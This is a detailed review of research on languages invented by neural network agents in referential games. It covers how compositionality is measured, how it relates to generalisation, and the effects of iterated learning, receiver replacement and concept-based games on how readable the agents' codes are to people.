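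The researchers examined two of these languages closely, one with a positional score of 0.70 and one with 0.05. Both gave over 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations. To find out what each position contributed, they swapped symbols between messages and checked what the receiver still got right.

In the 0.70 language, the receiver could identify the first attribute 89 per cent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68 per cent of the time from the second symbol alone. It used the first symbol to resolve ambiguous cases, much as an English speaker uses context to work out which kind of "bank" someone means. In the 0.05 language, the receiver could not identify either attribute more than 8 per cent of the time from any single symbol. Even with two of the three symbols intact, it got both attributes right in at most 8 per cent of cases.

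An analyst who works out one position of the 0.70 language can read one attribute of most messages. The 0.05 language cannot be decoded one position at a time like this, so a reader who had not found its hidden rule would need a dictionary of 10,000 entries, compared with 200 for a code that has one word per value. The researchers could not make sense of this language even though they had every message and knew the true attributes. The two languages had practically the same test score, so agents' success on new inputs is not evidence that a person could decode their code.

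Languages with a separate position for each attribute usually generalised, but many languages without one also did. Of all the languages with a positional score above 0.5, 90 per cent gave more than 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations. Of those scoring above 0.5 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement, 50 per cent reached that accuracy, compared with only 11 per cent of those above 0.5 for topographic similarity. These percentages pool worlds of every size, and may partly reflect which worlds tended to produce high scores.

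### How a network can use a tangled code

Kharitonov and Baroni tested the two languages they wrote by hand, the plain one and the one made of sums and differences. Which language was faster to learn, and which worked better for new combinations, depended on what the receiver had to report. To report the original values, the standard receiver needed about 5 passes through the training data with the plain language and 20 with the language of sums and differences. To report sums and differences, it needed 20 passes with the plain language and between 5 and 6 with the other. In a third task, the receiver had to report a different arithmetical mixture of the values, and accuracy on new combinations was zero with both languages.

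In their second experiment, receivers did have to report the original values, which gives a better idea of how a network might cope with a tangled code. The referents were points inside a circle. One language gave each point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The other gave its coordinates along axes turned by 45 degrees, so each of its symbols depended equally on both original coordinates. Receivers learned to report the original coordinates about equally well from either language. The last step in such a network multiplies and adds its internal numbers, so it can learn to undo a rotation as easily as to leave the numbers unchanged.

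A sender and receiver that learn together could settle on a similar transformation that suits their networks but makes no sense to people. Nobody has shown that this happened in the 0.05 language, but it would explain how a code could be regular enough for the receiver to interpret new messages even though an analyst can't find words in it.

Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that researchers should perhaps give up compositionality as a goal and aim directly for languages that agents learn quickly and can extend to new cases. They write that the interest in compositionality may come from a "human-centric bias". That bias is appropriate, however, if the goal is for people to read the messages.

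### A value that agents had rarely seen

Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, objected to how these experiments tested generalisation. When researchers hold out a random tenth of the combinations, agents have already seen each value in about 90 per cent of its possible pairings. Compositional structure ought to help most when a learner has met a word only once or twice and must use it in a new context.

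Auersperger and Pecina therefore repeated the game with two attributes of 100 values each, but made the value 0 very rare. During training it appeared only in the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test used the other 196 pairs containing 0. They compared the original type of network with one that used attention, which lets a network concentrate on one part of its input at a time. They ran each type 20 times.

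| Network | Ordinary new pairs right | New pairs with the rare value right | Positional disentanglement | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| With attention | 98% | 42% | 0.71 | 0.83 |

No pair of agents succeeded on the hard test with a language that scored low on both of these measures, but some pairs failed even though their languages were fairly compositional. Auersperger and Pecina concluded that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for generalisation, the reverse of what Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had found.

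The evidence that compositionality is necessary is limited, because the two kinds of agent differed in more than their languages. Auersperger and Pecina also trained receivers separately on handwritten, perfectly compositional messages. Receivers with attention got virtually every rare-value case right, but the original receivers averaged only 44 per cent. The original agents would therefore have struggled with the rare value even with a perfectly compositional language. Most of the agents with attention developed languages with high compositionality scores, so there were few chances to see one succeed with a low score.

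The experiment shows that agents can score high on an ordinary test and still fail completely on a harder one. The agents' mistakes were also quite regular. A receiver that didn't know the rare value in one position usually replaced it with the same wrong value every time, while reporting the other attribute correctly.

Auersperger and Pecina also replied to Kharitonov and Baroni, agreeing that one can always invent a task for which a tangled language is better, but arguing that the same basic features of the world matter repeatedly in real life. They expect many languages to have a word for water but not one for water on a windy day, because the plain word is more useful. That argument seems right for agents with many different tasks, but agents that play only one game have no such reason to prefer the features people use.

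### Synonyms and free word order

Another reply is that the languages were compositional and the measures missed it. Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, point out that human languages are full of irregularities. Basque speakers can put the words of a sentence in several orders, and "went" fuses the idea of going with the past tense. The free-order code for circles and squares also varies its word order. Each word always means the same thing, but when we compare the messages for different objects, the code's topographic similarity is only 0.5, while the fixed-order code scores 1.

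Conklin and Smith measured four kinds of variation, each on a scale from 0 to 1: synonymy (several symbols for one meaning), homonymy (several meanings for one symbol), word-order freedom, and entanglement (several parts of the meaning packed into the same positions). For synonymy, they took each meaning, found the position where the letter was most predictable, and divided the remaining uncertainty by the maximum possible. If the person Ollie is represented by A in that position half the time and B the other half, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The maximum for 26 letters is log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, so synonymy is 1 ÷ 4.7 = 0.21.

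Conklin reprinted the study in his doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). The agents described simple statements such as "Ollie loves Osgood" in messages of up to six letters. There were 25 possible subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects, giving 15,625 statements. The researchers tested the agents on a random set of new statements and on a harder set, chosen so that its combinations differed strongly from those in training. They used networks of three sizes and trained each size 20 times.

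| Size of network's hidden layer | Random new statements right | Harder new statements right | Synonymy | Average of the four kinds of variation | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98% | 73% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 98% | 82% | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 98% | 81% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

A perfectly regular language that Conklin and Smith wrote by hand scored 0.03 for average variation and 0.62 for topographic similarity, and a random one scored 0.99 and 0. The agents' languages scored in between. One of the least regular languages from the smallest networks still had a recognisable word order, with verbs mostly at the start, subjects in the middle and objects at the end. Early in training, agents with more regular languages did better on new statements, but this link faded later. Conklin and Smith take this to mean that a language has to become regular enough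 to generalise, after which further regularity makes little difference.

*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, accepts their account and reports that compositional structure reliably emerges once one allows for variation. Later work, including *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of people and large language models, has also used their measures.

The first difficulty with the argument is that Conklin and Smith treat generalisation as the sign that a language is compositional. On that assumption, any language that generalises counts as compositional, so their results can't settle whether a language can generalise without being compositional.

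The second is that their measures can't distinguish harmless variation from a tangled code. An English speaker can use either "sofa" or "couch" in the same sentence. In testing, the networks of Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues always sent the same message for the same referent. A network like that can change its word for Ollie only when the verb or the object changes, so a reader would need to know the rest of the sentence to know which word to expect. In the language of sums and differences, every value occurs equally often with every symbol, so its synonymy is 1, the same as for a random code.

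Synonyms and free word order do not explain the 0.05 language either, which leaves entanglement. When the researchers scrambled the order of symbols within its messages, the receiver's accuracy fell to 2 per cent for one attribute and 4 per cent for the other, so order mattered a great deal. Synonyms would have left each position devoted to one attribute, but every position carried nearly as much information about one attribute as about the other. Conklin and Smith count entanglement as a kind of variation, but they agree that a language in which every position encodes every part of the meaning would not be compositional.

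Conklin and Smith are probably right that low scores have led researchers to overlook some structure, but this doesn't make the languages easy to read. A synonymy of 0.46 means as much uncertainty as four or five equally common letters for each meaning, and 0.63 as much as nearly eight, even in the most predictable position. People manage with many synonyms in their own languages, but only after years of practice. Smaller networks did produce more regular languages, and Conklin and Smith found no significant relationship between a network's size and its accuracy on the harder test.

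### Newcomers to a finished language

A person who tries to read agents' messages did not help to shape the code, as the original receiver did while it learned. The third result in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* concerns receivers that also had no part in developing the language. The researchers took pairs of agents that had described at least 80 per cent of new combinations correctly, stopped the sender from learning further, and trained new receivers on its messages. Some new receivers had the same design as the originals, some had a hidden layer a tenth of the size, and some were feed-forward networks, which take in the whole message at once rather than symbol by symbol.

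The table gives the correlation between a language's positional disentanglement and how well new receivers did with it, for messages of three symbols and a vocabulary of 100.

| New receiver | Speed of learning | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Smaller | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Feed-forward | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The other two measures gave almost identical figures. Structure therefore mattered much more to newcomers than to the original receivers. The relationship mostly held for other message lengths, but it largely disappeared with 12-symbol messages and a 50-symbol vocabulary.

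If people resemble these new receivers, they should find compositional codes easier too. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues say that such codes are "certainly easier to read out by humans", but their evidence is that they themselves had difficulty reading the less compositional ones. The correlation between compositionality and speed of learning was weakest when the new receiver had a very different design from the original, and a person differs from both receivers far more than they differ from each other. The new receivers also had thousands of messages with the right answers attached, and could go through them hundreds of times.

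### Photographs and larger groups

All these experiments gave agents neat lists of attributes. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) instead used photographs from ImageNet, which has about 1.4 million images, and CelebA, which has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces. The receiver had to pick the right photograph from as many as 1,024, using a message of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. With 1,024 candidates, a single pair of agents chose correctly 96 per cent of the time for new ImageNet pictures and 89 per cent for new faces.

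Here, topographic similarity was almost useless for predicting how well agents would do. Its correlation with accuracy on new photographs was 0.09 for ImageNet and 0.08 for CelebA, and neither was significant. When the researchers trained agents with 1,024 candidates instead of 16, accuracy on new faces rose from 74.5 to 89 per cent, but topographic similarity, based on 40 labelled features such as glasses and blond hair, stayed at about 0.14.

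This test differs from the earlier ones because a new photograph isn't necessarily a new combination of familiar values. The low correlation could have several causes. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that agents may have used synonyms, or may have composed their messages from unlabelled features, such as the shape of a forehead or the angle of a smile. Bailey and colleagues add that the researchers calculated similarity from the image data given to the agents, which may not match how the agents learned to represent the images. If agents did describe forehead shapes, their language could be perfectly compositional and still confuse a reader looking for words like "blond".

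Agents' success didn't always carry over to other kinds of picture either. When the researchers tested ImageNet-trained agents on faces, average accuracy fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Two pairs of agents scored within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on ImageNet, but 28 and 68 per cent on faces.

In experiments with people, larger groups have developed more systematic languages. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a similar effect by training groups of 10 and 50 pairs, with senders and receivers constantly changing partners. For faces, accuracy was 89 per cent with one pair, 91.1 with 10 and 90.7 with 50. For ImageNet, it fell slightly, from 96.1 to 95.8 and 95.3. Training ten separate pairs and keeping the best one gave 90.7 per cent for faces and 97.6 for ImageNet. Larger groups therefore had no consistent advantage. They did better when senders regularly imitated the most successful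 sender in the group, which raised accuracy with 50 pairs to 92.8 per cent for faces and 96.7 for ImageNet.

Because topographic similarity was so uninformative, the researchers proposed judging languages by how quickly and how well new receivers could learn to use them for other tasks, such as recognising who was in a picture. Results on these tasks had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy on new photographs. The tasks measure how much useful information the messages contain, which can be a lot even if the language isn't compositional. In one task, a new network learned to draw a face from each message. The drawings were blurry but generally showed the right gender, make-up and hair colour, though not whether the person was smiling. An analyst can use such drawings to find out what the messages are about, but would still not know what any symbol means and so would need the network again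 to read the next message.

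## Teaching the language to new agents

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found that new receivers learn a language faster if it is compositional. This suggests that repeatedly replacing the agents, so that newcomers have to learn the language each time, could produce compositional languages. The idea comes from experiments on iterated learning in people, where each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way.

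### Chains of human learners

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, taught people invented labels for 27 scenes, each showing one of three shapes, in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. In their first experiment, the labels began as random strings of syllables. Each participant studied about half of the labelled scenes and then had to label all 27. Their answers, mistakes included, became the language taught to the next participant. The researchers ran four of these chains, each ten people long.

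The researchers expected compositional languages to appear. A learner who sees only half of a holistic language can't work out the rest, but one who notices a pattern can apply it to the missing scenes and so pass it on. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reports that the languages became easier to learn, but by losing words. One ended up with five words for all 27 scenes, and the smallest had two. A language with a single word is the easiest to learn, and the participants didn't need distinct words because they never had to tell anyone which scene they meant.

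In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015), two people learned the same language and then took turns as sender and receiver in a referential game, which gave them a reason to be precise. The next pair learned the labels that one of them had used last. The 12 scenes combined three shapes with four textures, and the chains developed languages in which one part of the word gave the shape and another the texture. When the same two people stayed for the whole experiment, the random labels they started with hardly changed. The combination of newcomers and communication therefore made the language compositional, while newcomers alone led to ambiguous languages and communication alone left the language holistic.

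The participants already spoke compositional languages, which might have influenced them. To check this, the researchers simulated learners that knew no language but had a general preference for simple descriptions, and got the same three results. We can't tell from the simulation whether neural networks have a similar preference, because the researchers built the preference into the simulated learners.

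### Generations of networks

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted the method to networks. Their agents played a referential game with 64 objects (eight colours and eight shapes) and messages of two symbols. Each generation had three phases:

1. **Learning.** An untrained sender studies objects paired with the previous generation's messages, which for the first generation are random. An untrained receiver then practises the game with this sender, whose language stays fixed for the time being.
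2. **Playing.** The two agents play the game for several thousand rounds, and both learn from their successes. Ambiguous messages often fail, so the agents tend to drop them.
3. **Passing on.** The sender produces messages for the objects, and the next sender learns from these.

People in the 2008 chains saw only half of the language, whereas here the main restriction is that the sender has little time to learn. Ren and colleagues use two small codes, with the same structure as Languages 1 and 2, to explain why this helps. In both languages, the red circle is AC. A network that learns this becomes more likely to start its message for a red square with A, because the two objects share a colour and networks tend to treat similar inputs alike. That is correct in Language 1, where the red square is AD, but wrong in Language 2, where it is BD. The network also becomes more likely to start its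 message for a blue circle with A, but this is wrong in both languages, so it favours neither. Learning one message in Language 1 therefore helps with learning another more often than it does in Language 2.

A network learning an irregular language picks up the regularities first and the exceptions later. Ren and colleagues saw this when they taught senders a scrambled language. The topographic similarity of the senders' own messages rose at first, then fell back to the level of the language they were learning. If learning stops near the peak, the sender passes on a more regular language than it received, and the gains add up over generations. The researchers varied the length of the sender's learning phase and averaged the results over the last ten of 80 generations.

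| Rounds of learning for each new sender | Success in the game | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 0.20 |
| 400 | 93% | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 95% | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 0.84 |

After 100 rounds, a sender has learned almost nothing from its predecessor, so each generation more or less starts again. After 8,000, it has learned many of the exceptions too. But even 8,000 rounds per generation gave far more structure than training a single pair throughout, which produced a similarity of about 0.3. The timing seems to matter less than having new learners at all.

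Ren and colleagues printed one complete language of each kind. The language from a single pair had a similarity of 0.23, and the one from 80 generations had 0.93. These are a few of their messages:

| Object | Single pair | After 80 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Blue box | aa | aa |
| Green box | fh | ea |
| Cyan box | af | ba |
| Blue circle | da | ab |
| Green circle | df | eb |
| Cyan circle | hb | bb |

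In the second language, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Someone who learned the eight colour letters and eight shape letters would correctly interpret the messages for 61 of the 64 objects. The other three would mislead them, because the green triangle has the same message as the green circle, and the messages for the yellow star and the red capsule are swapped, so "dh" looks like "red capsule" but means "yellow star". Ren and colleagues didn't test this language on readers, but it is about as close to Language 1 as any language agents have invented.

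The agents also became much better at communicating about combinations that were absent from training.

| Agents replaced in each generation | Success with 8 combinations absent | Success with 32 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 10% |
| Receiver only | 9% | 12% |
| Sender only | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

These results are striking for such a small world, since Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues' agents got none of the new combinations right in a world of 100 referents. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, unlike those of Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, topographic similarity was also strongly correlated with success on new combinations (0.93).

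Replacing agents with new ones also reduced the need for a small vocabulary. Topographic similarity reached 0.99 with eight symbols and still reached 0.79 with 72. The agents with 72 symbols succeeded with 83 per cent of new combinations, compared with roughly 15 per cent for agents that the researchers never replaced.

### Replacing only some of the agents

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, kept the same sender but replaced the receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, 50 times in all. The sender described 32 objects, in eight colours and four shapes, and the receiver had to choose among five candidates. Over 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, topographic similarity averaged 0.59, compared with 0.51 when the sender kept the same receiver. New receivers also learned these languages faster. One of the better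 languages scored 0.97, but the average language was still far from fully compositional.

They then gave the sender several receivers at once and replaced them one at a time. This worked less well, although they had expected it to work better because the sender would always have partners with different amounts of experience.

| Receivers replaced at a time | Success just after a replacement | Final topographic similarity |
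|---|---|---|
| The only one | 20% | 0.59 |
| One of two | 55% | 0.57 |
| One of ten | 82% | 0.56 |

When Li and Bowling replaced all the receivers together, similarity also reached 0.59 with groups of two and of ten. They think the sudden failure of communication explains this. Their training method gave senders a small bonus for varying their messages. While the game is going well, the reward for success outweighs this bonus. A completely new audience understands nothing, so the sender loses little by experimenting and may settle on a code that is easier to learn. If nine out of ten receivers still understand the old code, the sender has good reason to keep it. Their measurements support this explanation, because the variety of the sender's messages jumped after an abrupt replacement but not after a gradual one. When they halved the bonus, replacing receivers had too little effect to detect.

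Cogswell and colleagues tested gradual replacement in Task & Talk. They trained groups of five questioners and five answerers, and every 25,000 training steps they replaced one of each with an untrained agent. Newcomers learned only by playing with agents that already knew the language. On their stricter test, which held back whole pairs of values, accuracy rose from 13 to 46 per cent in the best case.Removing the oldest agents, removing mostly the worst-performing ones, and choosing at random made no consistent difference to the results.

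Groups with replacement also did better than single pairs with replacement, although Li and Bowling's result might suggest the opposite. This may be because Cogswell and colleagues replaced agents on both sides of the conversation, so new speakers as well as new listeners had to learn the language. Newcomers picked up the group's language. After about 3,000 steps, one new answerer already used a partly compositional code and even made the same mistakes as an older answerer, for instance over green circles. Answerers never talk to each other, so it must have learned these habits through the questioners they shared.

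### Partners that know each other too well

All these researchers attributed their results to learnability. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, offer a different explanation. Ordinary training lets the receiver overfit, which means it memorises the sender's messages for the training objects instead of learning something that would also work for other objects. Replacing the receiver removes what it memorised.

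They began with a proof that the agents' loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has two parts. For the reconstruction game:

loss = H(object | message) + the average, over messages, of D(best receiver, actual receiver)

The first part is how uncertain someone who knows the sender's code perfectly would still be about the object after seeing the message. It is zero if every message refers to just one object. The second part, which the researchers call the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the receiver's guesses are from those of the best possible receiver.

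Suppose the sender uses AC equally often for red circles and red squares. Even a perfect receiver can then only give each object a probability of one half, so the loss is 1 bit, all of it in the first part. If AC always means a red circle but the receiver gives that a probability of only one half, the loss is again 1 bit, but all of it is in the second part. The agents get the same score in both cases, although the code is at fault in the first and the receiver in the second.

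Rita and colleagues tracked the two parts of the loss during training. The agents trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values. The first part, which measures how ambiguous the messages are, soon fell almost to zero for both training objects and new ones. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, kept falling for training objects but rose for new ones, which clearly indicates overfitting.

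A receiver that is still learning also affects the language, because the sender does better with messages that the receiver can interpret from the few it knows. Once the receiver has memorised the whole language, any unambiguous message works, so the sender no longer has a reason to be regular. In a separate test, the researchers removed the co-adaptation part from the sender's training, and accuracy on new objects fell by 15 percentage points.

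To control overfitting, they replaced the receiver after every update to the sender and gave each new receiver a fixed amount of training. Fewer than 50 steps left it too poorly trained to be useful, and more than 250 let it overfit. In another version, they stopped training each receiver when it no longer improved on a separate set of objects. They also tried keeping one receiver throughout and using two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. Removing layer normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, also helped.

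| Treatment of the receiver | Attributes of new objects right | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58% | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 64% | 0.24 |
| Weight decay | 72% | 0.25 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 |
| New receivers, stopped at the right time | 95% | 0.39 |
| New receivers, best fixed amount of training | 95% | 0.42 |

These scores come from fresh receivers trained separately on the finished languages, so they reflect the quality of the language and not just the original partner's skill. Most of the improvement in accuracy was possible without newcomers, but the improvement in structure largely depended on them, since the best standard remedy raised topographic similarity only from 0.22 to 0.30.

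The result may also explain why Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found so little connection between compositionality and generalisation. Rita and colleagues found a strong connection when they varied how much training receivers got. Ordinary training produced only a narrow range of languages, all from badly overfitted pairs, which makes a connection hard to see. With photographs, the connection disappeared. When the agents trained on a hundredth of the CelebA faces, controlling the receiver raised accuracy on new faces from 39 to 69 per cent without raising topographic similarity.

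The two explanations overlap, because a receiver with limited training rewards the sender for a code that is easy to learn. Bailey and colleagues likewise conclude that resetting receivers and regularising them (restraining their overfitting) both encourage compositional languages, and suggest learnability as a possible reason. But overfitting by receivers can't account for all of Ren and colleagues' results. Replacing only the receiver did not improve their agents' success with new combinations, perhaps because each new receiver then had thousands of rounds in which to overfit. Replacing only the sender helped a great deal, whereas Rita and colleagues got no similar benefit from regularising the sender. A new sender's tendency to learn regularities before exceptions therefore probably has a separate effect.

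More recent work shows that iterated learning can make compositional codes more common without much improving generalisation. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), pairs of agents communicated about two hidden physical properties of what they saw. Iterated learning raised the share of runs that produced a compositional code from 20 to 54 per cent, but it raised average accuracy on new cases only from 77.7 to 79.3 per cent. With four agents instead of two, all 80 runs produced an almost perfectly compositional code, and accuracy on new cases reached 98.3 per cent.

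### Whether people would find the same languages easy

Training agents to cope with newcomers might also help people learn their languages, since a person would be another newcomer, but the newcomers in these experiments were all networks. In *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022) compared networks with people. People find more compositional languages easier to learn and more useful for communicating about new things, and larger groups of people create more structured languages. Networks had clearly matched only the first of these findings. The researchers suggest that networks lack two pressures that people face: limited memory, and having to both speak and listen.

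Memory limits can produce structure even when there is nothing to communicate. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people to recall meaningless sequences, then gave each person's attempts to the next person to learn. Over time, the sequences developed statistical patterns like those of language, which the researchers attribute to people remembering in chunks. Large networks, by contrast, can store the sequences, or a separate code for each partner. Galke and colleagues therefore recommend networks too small to memorise every message from every agent. This remedy remains unproven, since Resnick and colleagues looked for the point at which networks become large enough to stop composing messages and didn't find it. Ren and colleagues' short learning phase is only a partial substitute for limited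 memory, because a network that stops early could still learn the exceptions given more time, whereas a person might never learn them.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) have since tested the second pressure directly in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. They trained groups of ten agents to pick out a celebrity's photograph from ten, using a single symbol. In some groups, every agent alternated between sending and receiving, and receivers also learned to imitate the senders they heard. In others, five agents always sent and five always received. Two agents used the same symbol for the same scene 83 per cent of the time in the alternating groups, but only 14 per cent of the time in the fixed-role groups. The fixed-role agents still succeeded at the task 89 per cent of the time, because their receivers had learned a different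 language for each sender. Imitation accounts for only part of the gap, since agreement was 68 per cent in alternating groups without it and 19 per cent in fixed-role groups with it.

Someone studying a fixed-role group would need a separate dictionary for each sender, so alternating roles removes an obstacle for human readers. Toquebiau and colleagues also found that new agents learned a language faster when it was more widely shared. In a game about colours, a newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the least shared languages and fewer than 5,000 to learn the most shared. However, each message was a single symbol, so the agents could not develop compositional structure.

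A larger difficulty is that how easy a language is to learn depends on the learner. Kirby points out that iterated learning should fit a language to whatever machinery its learners have. Ren and colleagues' networks favoured codes like Language 1 because they received colour and shape as separate inputs. If they had received shape and "match" instead, the same process should have favoured Language 2. Kharitonov and Baroni's networks learned about equally well from ordinary coordinates and from coordinates along tilted axes, so passing a language through generations of such networks would do little to shift it from the tilted code to the one that people find simpler.

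In Toquebiau and colleagues' photograph game, for example, one symbol tended to go with faces that were smiling, young and blond, and another with grey-haired men who were not young. The agents largely agreed on how to use these symbols, but neither symbol has an obvious English equivalent.

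## Games that ask agents to name shared concepts

Passing a language on to new agents can make it more regular, but it doesn't determine which features of the world the language describes. Another approach is to change what the agents have to talk about. In an ordinary referential game, the sender describes one object and can use any detail that distinguishes it from the distractors. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, instead had agents describe what a set of objects had in common, such as being red triangles.

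One study compared three games in which a sender saw some target pictures and some distractors, and a receiver had to decide which of its own pictures were targets. In the reference game, both agents saw the same pictures, and the targets were all copies of a single picture. In the set game, they also saw the same pictures, but the targets were different examples of a concept, such as ten different red triangles. In the concept game, the two agents saw different examples of the same concept.

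Suppose the target in a reference game is a red triangle near the top left corner. The sender can describe its position or the exact shade of a few pixels, and the receiver will find it because it is looking at the same picture. In the set game, a detail is useful only if it separates ten targets from ten distractors. This rules out most incidental details, but the agents can still exploit a coincidence, such as the triangles in one game being slightly larger than the distractors. In the concept game, the receiver sees different triangles and different distractors, so the coincidence probably won't hold for them, and the sender has to describe something that matches the concept across sets of pictures.

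The agents' word for a concept need not mean what a person would mean by it. If most photographs of albatrosses showed the sea, agents could do well with a word for water. Mu and Goodman had a similar problem with their simplest pictures, even though they chose the distractors carefully. In a game about red triangles, a third of the distractors were red but not triangles, and a third were triangles but not red. The agents still tended to describe only the colour, which was enough for about 83 per cent accuracy. Mu and Goodman added some randomness to the sender's choice of symbols during training to get past this.

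### Shapes and birds

One set of pictures showed shapes in five forms and six colours. The reference game used the 30 combinations of form and colour. The other two games used 312 concepts, including single attributes ("red"), alternatives ("blue or rectangle") and negations ("circle and not yellow"). The other set of pictures was photographs of birds, with species as the concepts. Mu and Goodman tested the agents on new pictures of familiar concepts and on concepts absent from training. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

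| Pictures and game | Familiar concepts right | New concepts right | Unpredictability of messages (bits) | Adjusted mutual information | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reference | 97% | 98% | 7.3 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Shapes, set | 92% | 87% | 3.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Shapes, concept | 88% | 75% | 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Birds, reference | 93% | 89% | 5.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Birds, set | 89% | 78% | 5.2 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
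| Birds, concept | 88% | 73% | 4.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The fourth column is the entropy of the messages for a given concept. For shapes, 7.3 bits is equivalent to having about 160 equally common messages for the same concept, while 2.4 bits is equivalent to having about five. Agents in the concept game usually described red triangles as "deeee" (the letters are arbitrary labels for the agents' symbols) and occasionally as "edeee". Agents in the reference game had no usual message for red triangles. Adjusted mutual information measures how closely messages and concepts pair up, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect pairing.

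The agents in the harder games were less accurate, but their languages were more consistent. The comparison for shapes isn't quite fair, because the reference game involved fewer and simpler concepts. Mu and Goodman also tested each pair of agents on the games the other pairs had trained on, which removes this difference. When all the pairs played the reference game with shapes, topographic similarity was 0.63 for agents trained on concepts, 0.42 for those trained on sets, and 0.00 for those trained on the reference game.

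In the reverse test, agents trained on the reference game got only 56 per cent right in the set game and 50 per cent in the concept game, although these tests used the same 30 combinations of colour and form. Their messages about one red triangle evidently contained almost nothing that would help anyone recognise another.

Topographic similarity also rose in both the set game and the concept game as Mu and Goodman increased the number of targets. With only one target, giving the two agents different pictures produced more structure for birds but not for shapes.

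### What the claim of interpretability rests on

Mu and Goodman write that their games "greatly improve systematicity and interpretability". Their evidence is the three measures in the table and their own inspection of charts of the messages. They didn't ask anyone else to read the messages. They also trained receivers on human language, using correct descriptions of the shape concepts and captions that people had written for the birds. These receivers got 99.8 per cent right for shapes, so the agents' own languages clearly left something out. For birds, they got 79 per cent right for familiar species and 71 per cent for new ones, no better than receivers that used the agents' languages.

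Two of the three measures treat each message as an indivisible label. A holistic code, with one fixed, unrelated message for each of the 312 concepts, would score perfectly on both. High scores on these measures therefore show that the language is consistent, which would help a reader with a dictionary, but not that anyone could work out what a new message means. Topographic similarity does depend on the internal structure of messages, and it was only about 0.1 in the games with the full range of shape concepts.

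To interpret new messages, a reader needs to know the rules by which the language combines its parts. Mu and Goodman looked for such rules with a method based on tree reconstruction error, an existing measure.

### Rebuilding messages from their parts

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed tree reconstruction error as a direct test of whether one can build messages out of parts. The analyst has to know the attributes of each referent and choose a rule for combining parts, such as writing one after the other. A computer then searches for the set of parts (one for red, one for circle and so on) that comes closest to reproducing the agents' messages. The error is the remaining difference:

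error = the average, over all referents, of the distance between the real message and the rebuilt one

We can try this on Languages 1 and 2, with a colour symbol followed by a shape symbol as the rule and the number of wrong symbols as the distance. Language 1 has an error of 0, with A for red, B for blue, C for circle and D for square. In Language 2, C and D still work for the shapes, but the red circle is AC and the red square is BD, so choosing either A or B for red makes one of them wrong. The same goes for blue, so two of the four rebuilt messages contain a wrong symbol and the average error is 0.5.

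The analyst must restrict the rule in advance. Andreas points out that otherwise every code would have an error of zero, because the rule could list all the messages.

A language with low error isn't necessarily useful. Andreas trained 100 pairs of agents to communicate about pairs of coloured shapes. Languages with lower error had a smaller gap between results on familiar and new cases, but also tended to do worse overall. Some senders sent the same message whatever they saw, which is easy to rebuild from parts but gives the receiver no information. Andreas also compared the measure with human judgements, but only for English phrases, such as "graduate student" (compositional) and "gravy train" (not). Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower error (correlation −0.34).

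Korbak and colleagues tried seven measures, and only tree reconstruction error detected all their regular codes. Most of the other six handled simple overlap, as when "blue circle" refers to things that are both blue and circles, but missed some other kinds of regularity.

| Kind of regularity | Example | Measures that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple overlap | "hf" is a blue square, "hi" a blue circle | Nearly all |
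| Word order | "da" is a blue circle, "ad" a yellow square | Tree reconstruction error and some others |
| Negation | "ax" is a blue box, "a!x" a blue circle (literally "blue not-box") | Tree reconstruction error and some others |
| Context | "e" if only the colour matters, "c" if only the shape does, "ec" if both do | Only tree reconstruction error |
| Mixed attributes | One symbol for the sum of the colour and shape numbers, another for the difference | Only tree reconstruction error |

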